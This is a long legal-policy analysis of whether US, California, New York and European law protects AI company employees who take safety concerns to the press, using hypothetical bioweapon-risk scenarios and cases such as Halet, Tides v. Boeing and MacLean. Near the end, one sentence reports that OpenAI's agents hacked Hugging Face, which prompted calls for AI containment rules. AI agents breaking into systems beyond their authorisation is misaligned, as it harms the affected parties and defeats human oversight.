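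The judgment confirmed that the Convention can protect disclosures about conduct that is legal but "reprehensible". The public interest in disclosure is generally strongest when the conduct is illegal, weaker when it is only reprehensible, and weaker still when it is merely controversial. Where the conduct is legal and part of the employer's normal business, an insider may go directly to the media if necessary, because complaining to managers would achieve little.

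Four of the dissenting judges warned that this made the law too uncertain. They argued that it is fairly easy to identify illegal conduct but much harder to decide which legal conduct is reprehensible. Their criticism has some force for AI, where experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But the majority's approach is more useful where technology changes faster than the law, as long as courts require more than a difference of opinion.

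### Applying the six criteria to the example

In version A, the public interest is very strong, because the company broke a safety promise about a weapon that could kill many people. The employee has read the passage, so there is little doubt that the information is genuine. The choice of channel is the difficulty, because Guja had no reporting procedure, whereas this employee could use the AI Office's anonymous tool or go to a national authority. Going directly to a newspaper would therefore be risky unless the employee had a good reason to distrust both. If the employee had reported first and the authority had done nothing, nearly every criterion would favour publication.

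In version B, *Halet* makes it easier to justify going directly to the press, because releasing models is the developer's normal business and an authority may have no power over a lawful release. The public interest in the disclosure is less certain. The employee would have to persuade a court that the release was reprehensible, for example because the company knew about the novice's success and chose to ignore it. If managers had considered the trial carefully and reached a different conclusion, the disclosure would look more like one side of a technical argument. The employee would have a stronger case after asking the AI Office to look at the trials, even if the Office could do nothing.

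The outside biologists could rely on Article 10 of the Convention, because the Court considers the actual working relationship rather than a person's formal status. The hospital salesperson would struggle, because insiders must check their information as far as they can, and the Court has refused to protect someone who repeated a rumour. An employee who published mainly to take revenge for a missed promotion could still qualify under Article 15 of the Directive but would have a weaker claim under the Convention, where motive matters more.

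The Convention is also a slow remedy. Halet waited more than ten years from his disclosure to the final judgment. National courts can apply the same criteria earlier, as Luxembourg's did in his case, but an insider cannot be sure they will do so correctly.

### Publishing dangerous technical details

Before *Halet*, the Court weighed the public interest against the harm to the employer. It now considers all the harm a disclosure is likely to cause, including to other people and the public. It also considers why the information was secret. A redaction that protects public safety therefore carries more weight than one that protects a company's reputation.

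A laboratory protocol for a biological weapon would almost certainly fail this test. The tax returns Halet disclosed helped ordinary readers understand the debate, but few readers could learn anything from the protocol, and some of those who could might use it. Publishing it would probably also fail under the Directive, because it would not be necessary for revealing the breach.

Even a careful summary carries some risk, because potential attackers can learn from it which model is worth trying, and the company would certainly raise this in court. But the model is already available, and people who know about the danger can press the company to restrict it. The employee can lower the risk by not revealing which part of the work the model helped with, and by warning the AI Office shortly before publication so that it can act. Warning the company could also help, but it would give the company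 time to ask a court to stop the story.

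## Is going public ever protected in the United States?

American law protects some people who take a warning to the press, but most of them work for the government. The laws that protect staff at private AI companies list who may receive a report, and those lists don't include journalists. An AI employee who wants to go public has to rely on labour law, court-made rules about dismissal, and free-speech law, none of which was designed for AI whistleblowers.

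### Why the California laws stop short of the press

SB 53, as FindLaw reproduces it, and the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) protect only disclosures to the public bodies and people at work that they list. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger may be imminent. The federal trade-secret immunity requires a disclosure "in confidence", so it does not cover a newspaper article.

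SB 53 prohibits contracts that block reports to the listed recipients, but nothing in it stops a developer from forbidding its staff to talk to journalists. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion piece by two whistleblower lawyers, overstates this protection when it claims that the law prohibits confidentiality agreements that would bar employees from "speaking publicly".

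California comes closest to protecting a public statement in section 1102.5's rule on testimony, which applies even if reporters are in the room. In version A of the example, where the company skipped a test it had promised, the employee could tell a legislative committee so in open session, and the company could not lawfully fire the employee for it. But the employee would first need a committee willing to hear the testimony, and would have to leave out trade secrets.

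Outside experts are not on the lists either. In October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that the company accused the three of violating its rules on sensitive information. They had allegedly shared it with an external AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

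If the researchers gave the group confidential information, neither California law would protect that disclosure. They could still have a claim if they had earlier made a protected report to a manager and that report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them for the leak alone.

### *Tides v. Boeing*

A federal appeals court has considered whether protection for reports to a list of official recipients also covers disclosures to a newspaper. In 2007 Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann worked at Boeing as auditors, testing the computer controls behind its financial reporting. They complained to management that outside contractors had too much authority over the audits, and they felt pressured to give good ratings. A reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* approached them both. Neumann talked to her at his home, and Tides sent her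 internal emails and documents after he received a poor performance review. Boeing monitored their work computers, found the messages and fired them for releasing information without approval.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, or who "cause information to be provided" to one of them. The auditors argued that a newspaper story can do this, because it may eventually reach Congress or a regulator.

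The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the argument. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Silverman (2011) wrote for the court that accepting it would protect virtually any disclosure to anyone and make the list pointless. Congress could have added the media to the list, or protected "any disclosure", as it had done for government employees.

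The Supreme Court declined to review the case in October 2011 (Arnold, *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*). Whistleblower Network News' *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* (2011) called the Ninth Circuit's decision a major setback and took it to mean that going to the media can never be protected under the Act. That slightly overstates the ruling, because the judges did not decide whether a separate clause, about assisting with legal proceedings, might cover disclosures to the press. The National Whistleblowers Center had argued that it might, but the judges declined to address the question because the auditors had not relied on that clause.

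*Tides* interprets a federal statute, so a California court would not have to follow it when reading SB 53. But an AI employee would probably still lose this argument. The same reasoning fits SB 53 well, and SB 53's wording is even less helpful to a leaker because it lacks the phrase about causing information to be provided.

### When a government employee goes to a reporter

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees, protects "any disclosure" that the employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It does not limit who may receive the information, and Silverman cites earlier decisions that applied it to disclosures to the press. It does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" or disclosures of information that an executive order requires officials to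 keep secret for national defence or foreign affairs.

Robert MacLean was an air marshal, an armed officer who guards passenger flights. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its marshals about a hijacking plot. A few days later it cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas, where MacLean was stationed, until early August. A supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an official in the inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done. MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress criticised them, and the TSA reversed them within 24 hours. The agency fired MacLean in 2006, after he admitted that he was the source.

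MacLean did not dispute before the Supreme Court that TSA regulations prohibited his disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), seven of the nine justices held that a regulation is not a "law" under the exception. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the Act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The statute authorizing the regulations did not prohibit the disclosure either, because it left the TSA to decide what to prohibit.

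The government warned that this result would make security secrets depend on the judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. The Court called the concern legitimate but left it for Congress or the President to address. Its decision removed the main obstacle to MacLean's claim, but did not settle whether the claim met the Act's other requirements, which the lower court had sent back for a decision.

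US law therefore protects some disclosures to the press. For federal employees, the protection can cover security-sensitive information and dangers that involve no violation of law.

A recent case shows how the Act can apply to AI. A fellow at the Department of Veterans Affairs analysed 716,000 benefit claims and found that an AI tool meant to speed them up was delaying them by five days on average. He warned his supervisor and the chief technology officer, and described the problems in a blog post. The department removed him in July 2021. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived his case in September 2026, finding that he had alleged gross mismanagement in enough detail. The case shows that a federal employee can challenge a harmful AI tool without first proving that it broke a law. It does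 not test whether unauthorised publication is protected, because the agency had approved the blog post.

The Act does not cover the staff of private AI companies. Suppose that in version B, where the company followed every rule, a federal scientist had watched the trials alongside the developer's tester. The scientist might be able to tell a reporter about the danger and keep the job, but the tester would have no such right. Even the scientist should not publish the hidden passage, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets and, as a statute, probably counts as a "law" that prohibits the disclosure.

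Many AI developers sell to the government, and a separate statute protects employees of federal contractors, as Gitau and colleagues point out. But that statute also covers only disclosures to listed recipients, who include members of Congress and inspectors general but not the press.

### Talking about working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together to improve their pay or working conditions, including by taking their case to the public. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so it would not protect the head of a safety team or the outside biologists in version A.

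A danger to the public is not in itself a working condition. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, refused to protect two nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were concerned for the residents, not the staff. AI testers who published a letter about a dangerous model would face the same objection. They would have a better case if they complained that managers rushed their tests or punished people for recording bad results.

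Criticising the product is also risky. In a 1953 case involving the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Workers who do mention the dispute can still lose protection. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court let a sandwich franchisee fire workers whose posters suggested that customers could fall ill because staff had no paid sick leave.

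California's own rule is broader in one respect, because it protects an employee who speaks alone. Section 232.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers to punish an employee for disclosing information about working conditions. It does not specify who must receive the information, so it can cover an interview with a newspaper. However, it does not permit employees to disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information.

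Another California provision, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, could matter more in version A. It restricts agreements that stop employees from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace", which include any conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. It doesn't list permitted recipients either. The employee could argue that skipping the promised test was unlawful under SB 53, and that the company therefore cannot use the non-disclosure agreement to punish the employee for saying so publicly. But the provision is part of the state's anti-discrimination law, and a judge might limit it to the mistreatment of workers. It also lets companies protect their trade secrets, and does not help the employee in version B.

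### Dismissals that violate public policy

California courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy. CalChamber's *whistleblower protections*, a guide for employers, says that firing someone for reporting violations would probably be unlawful even without section 1102.5.

The policy must come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector claimed his employer fired him for objecting to shipments of defective aircraft parts. The California Supreme Court let him sue on the basis of federal aviation safety regulations. Green had complained inside the company, though, and a court might be less sympathetic to someone who went to a newspaper.

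In version A, the employee could argue that SB 53 expresses a policy of informing the public, since it requires developers to publish safety documents and bans misleading statements. The company would reply that the same law allows redactions and directs employees' warnings to officials. That reply is convincing if the employee disclosed test questions or laboratory details, but much weaker if the employee disclosed only that the company skipped a promised test, because none of SB 53's grounds for redaction seems to cover that fact. No California court has decided the point yet.

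In version B, the employee would have to identify a policy against releasing a model that meets the company's own threshold. SB 53 recognises catastrophic danger as worth reporting, but a court would probably hesitate to infer a right to tell the press from that.

### What the First Amendment adds

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers. An AI company can fire someone for giving an interview without violating it.

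The First Amendment becomes relevant if the company asks a judge to forbid publication, because a court order is an act of government. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled that a judge could order people to stop posting software that revealed trade secrets, if the trade-secret claim was sound. The court stressed that the secrets were purely technical and had little to do with public debate. An employee of an AI company could argue that evidence of a skipped safety test does bear on public debate.

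The employee's promise of secrecy weakens this argument. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after promising not to. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the source from suing them, because the law on promises applies to everyone, including the press. A company could use the same reasoning against an employee who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

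### The source takes more risk than the journalist

A journalist has made no promise to the developer and is in a much safer position. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call about teachers' pay negotiations. He had played no part in the interception, and the subject was a matter of public concern. The Court expressly left open whether the same rule would cover trade secrets. A company might therefore sue a reporter who knew a secret came from someone bound to keep it, and it would have a stronger case if the reporter had helped take the files.

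A journalist's legal protection does not extend to the source. California's shield law stops courts from holding reporters in contempt for refusing to name their sources. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a state appeals court applied the law when Apple tried to find out who had leaked its product plans to news websites. But a company can often identify a source without the reporter's help, as Boeing did when it identified its two auditors by searching its own systems.

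### How much can the employee say?

Exposure depends heavily on what the employee reveals. The table gives possible statements for each version, all by an employee who works in California and has not yet left the company.

| What the employee does | Version A: the company skipped a promised test | Version B: the company followed every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the evidence | Posts the hidden passage | Posts the trial records |
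| Describes it in general terms | "The company released this model without the second test it had promised." | "I watched this model help a novice past a difficulty that stops most untrained people." |
| Mentions a report | "I have sent the Attorney General a report about this model." | The same |
| Gives an opinion based on public facts | "The published report should say whether outside biologists repeated the test." | "The company's published threshold is too high." |

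**Publishing the evidence** is the riskiest choice in both versions. The company could fire the employee, sue for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, and ask a court to order the material removed. The federal immunity would not apply. If the company had given the required notice of that immunity and the court found the misuse wilful and malicious, it could also award exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary damages.

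In version A, the employee has one good argument against the trade-secret claim, which is that the company cited public safety, not trade secrecy, when it redacted the passage. The company would have to show that the passage is a trade secret. But it may have had both reasons and stated only one, and the contract claim would remain either way. The trial records in version B are more likely to contain testing methods that a competitor could use.

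A general description carries less risk of a trade-secret lawsuit than a detailed one. In *MacLean*, the government drew a similar distinction, telling the Court that the statute did not require the TSA to stop an employee from saying that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as the employee did not specify which ones. A private contract can be much stricter. Boeing's policy presumed that all of the company's non-public information was confidential, and an AI developer's agreement could cover even one sentence about the test.

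In version A, the employee could defend that sentence with section 12964.5 and the public-policy argument, but both are untested for AI safety. In version B, the company has done nothing unlawful, so neither argument is strong. The company would probably be free to fire the employee and could well win a contract claim, though it would have to prove its losses from the breach.

The company might also sue for defamation. Truth is a complete defence, and the lawsuit would let the employee demand the company's records of the test, which might discourage the company from suing. In California, people sued over statements on public issues can ask a judge to dismiss weak claims early and order the other side to pay their legal fees. This helps less against a contract claim, because the company can produce the signed agreement.

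An employee who publicly says only that they have reported to the Attorney General reveals no technical information. A broad confidentiality agreement might still forbid the statement, since Boeing-style policies can treat any non-public fact as confidential. The main unsettled question is what happens if the company then fires the employee. Because only the report is protected, the employee would argue that it contributed to the dismissal. The company would have to prove that it would have fired anyone who made such an announcement, whether or not they had reported anything.

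That would be hard to prove if the company usually tolerates employees talking about their work online, and easier if it had a clear media policy that it had enforced before. The announcement also reveals who the employee is, so it makes little sense for someone the company has not yet identified.

A fired employee can put much more on the public record by suing. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer in California filed a lawsuit claiming that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). California law generally protects statements in court papers from defamation claims, and journalists may report what the papers allege, apart from trade secrets filed under seal.

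**An opinion based on public facts** carries the least legal risk, because it discloses nothing the employee promised to keep secret. A promise not to criticise the company, like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, could still prohibit it. Hinting at hidden evidence adds risk. "Anyone can see from the framework that this threshold is too high" is an opinion about a public document, but "If you had seen what I saw, you would not use this model" implies undisclosed facts, and the company could call it defamatory or a breach of the employee's agreement.

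Private employers can generally dismiss employees for what they say, even for a careful opinion. In California, however, Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, and in 1979 the state's Supreme Court read this to include publicly supporting a cause. An employee who argues that the legislature should set a lower threshold for all developers therefore has a better claim to protection than one who argues only that their own employer set its threshold too high. A court would still have to decide whether the company objected to the employee's politics or to the criticism of its product.

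## Should the law protect AI insiders who go public?

US lawmakers have mostly chosen not to protect private-sector staff who go public. The main federal proposals on AI whistleblowers would protect more people than SB 53 does, but only when they warn an official, a member of Congress or someone inside the company. In July 2026 two nonprofits proposed extending protection to public disclosures, with a rule similar to Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive.

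### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The leading bill is S. 1792, US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with Chris Coons and four other senators from both parties, and it went to the Senate committee that handles labour law. Its sponsors present it as a response to AI companies' exit and non-disclosure agreements, which they say discourage employees from speaking out, according to Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

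The bill would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it has no test based on job duties or computing power, so it could cover the hospital salesperson in version B of the example as well as the test team. Covered workers could report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to deal with the problem. This would include a report made in a private meeting with a senator, which SB 53 does not clearly cover.

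The bill covers violations of federal law and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It also covers dangers that break no law if they are "substantial and specific" and threaten public safety, public health or national security. This standard is much easier to meet than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and could cover a model whose bad medical advice kills patients in separate incidents.

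To be protected, the employee must also be reporting a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete those words, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They expect courts to take years to decide what an appropriate response is, and they warn that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

They overstate one part of the problem when they write that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. The bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation, so an employee who made a reasonable mistake about either point would still be protected.

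Timing is a more serious problem. When an employee is the first to discover a danger, the company has not yet failed to respond to it. Read literally, the bill would not protect that first warning, even if the employee gave it only to a manager. A court would probably try to avoid such an odd result, but deleting the words would remove the doubt.

In version A, the company skipped a test that its framework had promised. This breaches SB 53, but the bill does not count breaches of state law as violations. The employee could instead use the danger clause, because the company had a worrying score and did not take the steps it had already decided on for such a score. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of disclosures.

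In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin suggests a different change, which would cover any failure by a company to follow its own safety protocols. She believes it would have protected employees who told the press about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. That seems wrong, because the bill would still not list the press as a recipient. Her proposal would fit a report to an official in version A very well, but it might also encourage companies to write vaguer protocols.

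In version B, where the company followed every rule, the bill would probably protect a report about how the model helped the novice. The company would say it responded appropriately by testing the model and comparing the score with its threshold. The employee should therefore say not only that the model is dangerous but also what was wrong with the company's response, for example that the assessment ignored the novice's success.

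### What the bill would leave out

The bill would not give the employee immunity under trade-secret law. It forbids employers from threatening or harassing people for a protected report, so the employee could argue that a lawsuit over the report is harassment. But the bill protects only a "lawful act", and the company would reply that disclosing a trade secret is lawful only where section 1833(b), the existing federal immunity, allows it. That section requires a suspected violation of law.

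The bill labels a poor response to a danger an "AI violation", but only for its own purposes, and it does not require companies to respond. In version B, the employee could win a case over a dismissal and still lose one over trade secrets. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends immunity from civil and criminal liability for all protected disclosures. Congress could solve much of the problem by adding substantial and specific dangers to section 1833(b).

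Outside evaluators would also have patchy protection. The bill would cover the biologists in version A if the developer paid them directly as contractors. If they worked for a testing firm, the bill would stop the firm from punishing them, but it probably wouldn't stop the developer from doing so. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often test models under an unpaid partnership. Their proposal would protect any person or organisation to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

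An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won could get the job back, twice the lost pay, and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration, whereas SB 53 allows forced arbitration.

Double back pay may be less generous than it sounds, because courts disagree about whether it includes shares the employee has not yet earned. Median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% in equity, according to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues. If a court counted only the cash, an engineer awarded double back pay would receive between 86% and 112% of the pay lost. Gitau and colleagues recommend explicitly including equity in back pay.

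They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation. A company with $500 million in revenue could be fined $5 million, which is 500 times California's maximum civil penalty for retaliation against one employee. Other proposals include criminal penalties for managers who retaliate and temporary permission to stay in the country for workers whose visas depend on their employer. The visa proposal matters a great deal because many of the people at AI companies who might report a danger are not US citizens.

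### Other bills before Congress

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to attach similar protections to the annual defence bill. Congressional Record (2026) lists their proposal as amendment 6115, which the Senate ordered to "lie on the table". This meant the Senate could vote on it later, but it was not yet part of the bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered it the best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

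The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much broader discussion draft, US Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section has the same recipients and remedies as S. 1792, but defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law. It also covers disclosures under a part of the US Code that protects federal employees who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger.

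This cross-reference may be meant to cover version B, without the disputed words about the company's response. But a company could argue that a private employee cannot make a disclosure under provisions written for government staff. Naming the danger in the section itself would be much safer. The draft also would not protect AI workers who go to the press, as the air marshal Robert MacLean did, because it covers only disclosures to listed recipients.

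For three years, the draft would pre-empt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) treats the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as covered, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes only that the draft could pre-empt them.

DLA Piper's caution is sensible, because the draft might block some parts of SB 53 and not others. The draft defines development to include testing a model before release and deciding whether it meets a safety threshold, which is much of what SB 53's frameworks cover. States could still regulate what happens on or after release, so the transparency report might remain in force. SB 53's whistleblower provisions concern how companies treat their staff, so California could argue that they do not regulate development. A company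 would reply that the provisions apply only to frontier developers.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, would survive because it applies to every industry, and an employee could use it to report a breach of the draft's own transparency rules. But it would not protect an employee who reported a danger that broke no law. If Congress overrode SB 53's whistleblower provisions and the draft's cross-reference failed, a California employee in version B would have less protection than today.

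The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July the draft's sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, US Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require yearly independent audits of whether large developers follow their safety frameworks. It would also let the Commerce Department set standards for how developers justify redactions, which SB 53 leaves largely to the company.

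The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting instead of separate state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The announcement does not mention whistleblowers. A national standard on those subjects would threaten SB 53's publication duties more directly than its retaliation rules. But without those duties, employees would have fewer state-law violations to report.

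After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought a committee session in September to amend the bill with language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### New York and Illinois

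New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. These laws create new duties, and insiders could report breaches of them. Insiders there can also use general state whistleblower laws that cover reports of dangers as well as violations.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes members of Congress and state legislators. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when they reasonably fear that the employer would destroy evidence.

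In version B, a New York employee could therefore raise the danger with a manager and then report it to the state Attorney General, without having to show that it is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of legal violations. Illinois is another exception, because its Whistleblower Act has also covered substantial and specific dangers since January 2025.

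Neither state's general law lists the press as a recipient. The table compares New York's law with SB 53 and the two federal proposals with a detailed whistleblower section.

| Law or proposal | Contractors | Danger that breaks no law | Individual members of Congress | Press or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only a catastrophic risk | Unclear | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, individuals | Yes | Yes | No |
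| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |

### A proposal to protect public disclosure

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues. Besides the changes already described, they proposed that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protect people who go public in any of these situations:

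- They have already reported the matter internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- They reasonably believe there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believe that a report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The proposal would not protect the disclosure of classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that insiders must now either stay within official channels, even when these demonstrably don't work, or lose all protection by going public. They also suggest that public disclosure could be an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies would be free to innovate and insiders could warn people quickly if a risk appeared.

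Ganz and Koch, two of the four people behind this proposal, took the opposite position that same month. In their guide to drafting whistleblower laws, they acknowledge that international best practice protects some public disclosures, but they "would not recommend it" in the United States. The only objection they give is that it would be unprecedented there. There is more precedent than they suggest, since federal employees can already be protected when they go to the press.

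The proposal would let an insider publish after only an internal report, while Article 15 of the EU Directive normally requires a report to an authority first. If a company responded slowly, its secrets could become public before any official had a chance to look at the problem. Insiders also wouldn't know how long "a reasonable period" is, so Congress should set a deadline.

The futility rule needs more work. In version B, the employee could go straight to a newspaper by arguing that any report would be futile because California's Attorney General has no clear power to act. Employees could make the same argument about almost every lawful danger, so those with the most disputable evidence would have the easiest route to the press. Congress could avoid this by requiring employees to report to an authority first, even one that is unlikely to act, unless reporting would put the employee or the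 evidence at risk.

### When officials cannot act

The best reason to protect public disclosure is that an authority may have no power to act on a danger. Ganz and Koch think that having an agency with that power is as important as protecting whistleblowers. In version B, customers, investors and legislators might be able to influence the company when the Attorney General could not, but only if they knew about the danger.

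Public pressure has worked quickly in some cases. OpenAI changed its exit agreements within a week of the first news report, and the Transportation Security Administration restored its air marshals' missions within a day of MacLean's disclosure. But anyone could understand those problems, and both organisations could fix them easily. In version B, the public would hear one employee's account of a test that outsiders could not repeat, and the company would lose money by withdrawing the model.

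Evidence from other industries mostly supports giving insiders a good authority to report to. Ganz and Koch cite figures showing that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Luskin credits whistleblower tips with about 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. These figures show that insiders know things that auditors and officials miss, but not that insiders achieve more by going public. Whistleblowers who sue over fraud against the government must initially file their complaints in secret.

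The government also has strong powers against fraud and pays rewards to people who report it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward, and an AI employee may report something that no agency has authority to punish. AI whistleblowers can't be expected to achieve similar results unless the authorities have similar powers.

The case of Theranos, a company that sold unreliable blood tests, shows how much a regulator's powers matter. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee, wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories, while her former colleague Tyler Shultz helped a Wall Street Journal reporter. The agency sent inspectors, found an immediate danger to patients and later revoked the laboratory's certificate. Press coverage probably added pressure, but the agency could act because it had standards to apply and the power to enforce them.

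AIWI's survey of staff at frontier companies suggests that AI employees have little faith that officials would do as much for them. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so its survey may not represent the whole industry, but the result is plausible because the official channels are so new. Ganz and Koch think the belief that nothing will happen is the main deterrent to reporting.

Protecting public disclosure could also improve the official channels. A manager or official who knows that an employee may lawfully take an ignored warning to a newspaper three months later has a good reason to answer it. A right to publish can therefore be useful even if employees almost never use it.

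### What publication could cost

The worst outcome would be a disclosure that helps someone build a weapon. The proposal's exclusion for classified information would not prevent this, because most of a private company's documents are not classified. A laboratory protocol written by the company's own biologists could be extremely dangerous yet unclassified, and an employee who posted it might keep the proposal's protection from retaliation.

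Congress could borrow a limit from the EU Directive and protect only disclosures that an insider reasonably thinks are necessary to reveal the problem. It should probably go further and exclude technical instructions for weapons from protection, whatever the insider believed. A frightened and angry employee is poorly placed to judge what a hostile biologist could learn from a document.

S. 1792 covers security flaws that could let someone steal a model. Publishing such a flaw before the company has fixed it would make the theft easier. Security researchers commonly tell the company first and publish only after a deadline, often 90 days. A whistleblower law could require the same, and allow the insider to publish only that the company left a serious flaw open, not how to exploit it.

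Disclosure to rivals is a smaller problem. Rivals would learn something from test methods or training techniques, but very little from hearing that a company skipped a safety test. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good reason to limit what insiders may publish, but a weak reason to stop them from going public.

In version B, the employee might be mistaken, and colleagues who watched the same trials might disagree. A public warning could frighten people and drive away the company's customers before anyone had checked it. False alarms could also lead people to ignore a later warning that was correct. The company might struggle to defend itself, because evidence that the model is safe could contain the same dangerous details as the evidence against it.

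Protecting only insiders who reasonably believe their claims would exclude careless accusations, but not honest mistakes by competent people. Outside review before publication would catch more of these mistakes. Lawmakers have to weigh those that remain against warnings that never reach anyone. A false alarm about a biological weapon could cost a developer a great deal of money, but thousands of people could die if a real danger went unreported. That supports accepting some false alarms, although a very low standard would make each warning less useful.

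If employees could publish trial results, a company might run fewer trials, write down less or show the results to fewer people. This could leave everyone less safe, including the company. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Companies already have an incentive to limit what they record and share, because an employee might report them or a court might order them to produce their records. Protecting public disclosure would add to that incentive.

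Lawmakers can counter that incentive by requiring the tests and the records. The Great American AI Act draft would make large developers keep audit reports and supporting material for five years and give a federal official access to the unredacted versions on request. Rules like these would also make it easier to check an insider's claim after publication.

### Routes between the regulator and the press

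An employee who is unsure about a danger may benefit most from talking to an independent expert. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously question independent experts, whom they and AIWI select together, but the insiders must not reveal confidential information. In version B, the employee could ask whether experts would worry about a model that helped a novice with a certain kind of task. The answer might correct a mistaken fear, but the experts could not judge the company's trials without seeing the details.

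The law could allow a fuller consultation by letting employees send the trial records to a small, designated panel of cleared experts. The panel would have secure computers and no financial ties to the developer. It could then publish a conclusion without the technical details, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions, but the employee could start this review without the company's consent.

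Congress could build such a panel on the FRONTIER Act, which would allow expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, although only to advise on licences for the organisations that assess developers. Those organisations could also be useful recipients of staff reports. Under the earlier draft, they would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate as well as whether it followed its framework, so they could look at a complaint like the one in version B. But that draft does not list them among those to whom staff may safely report.

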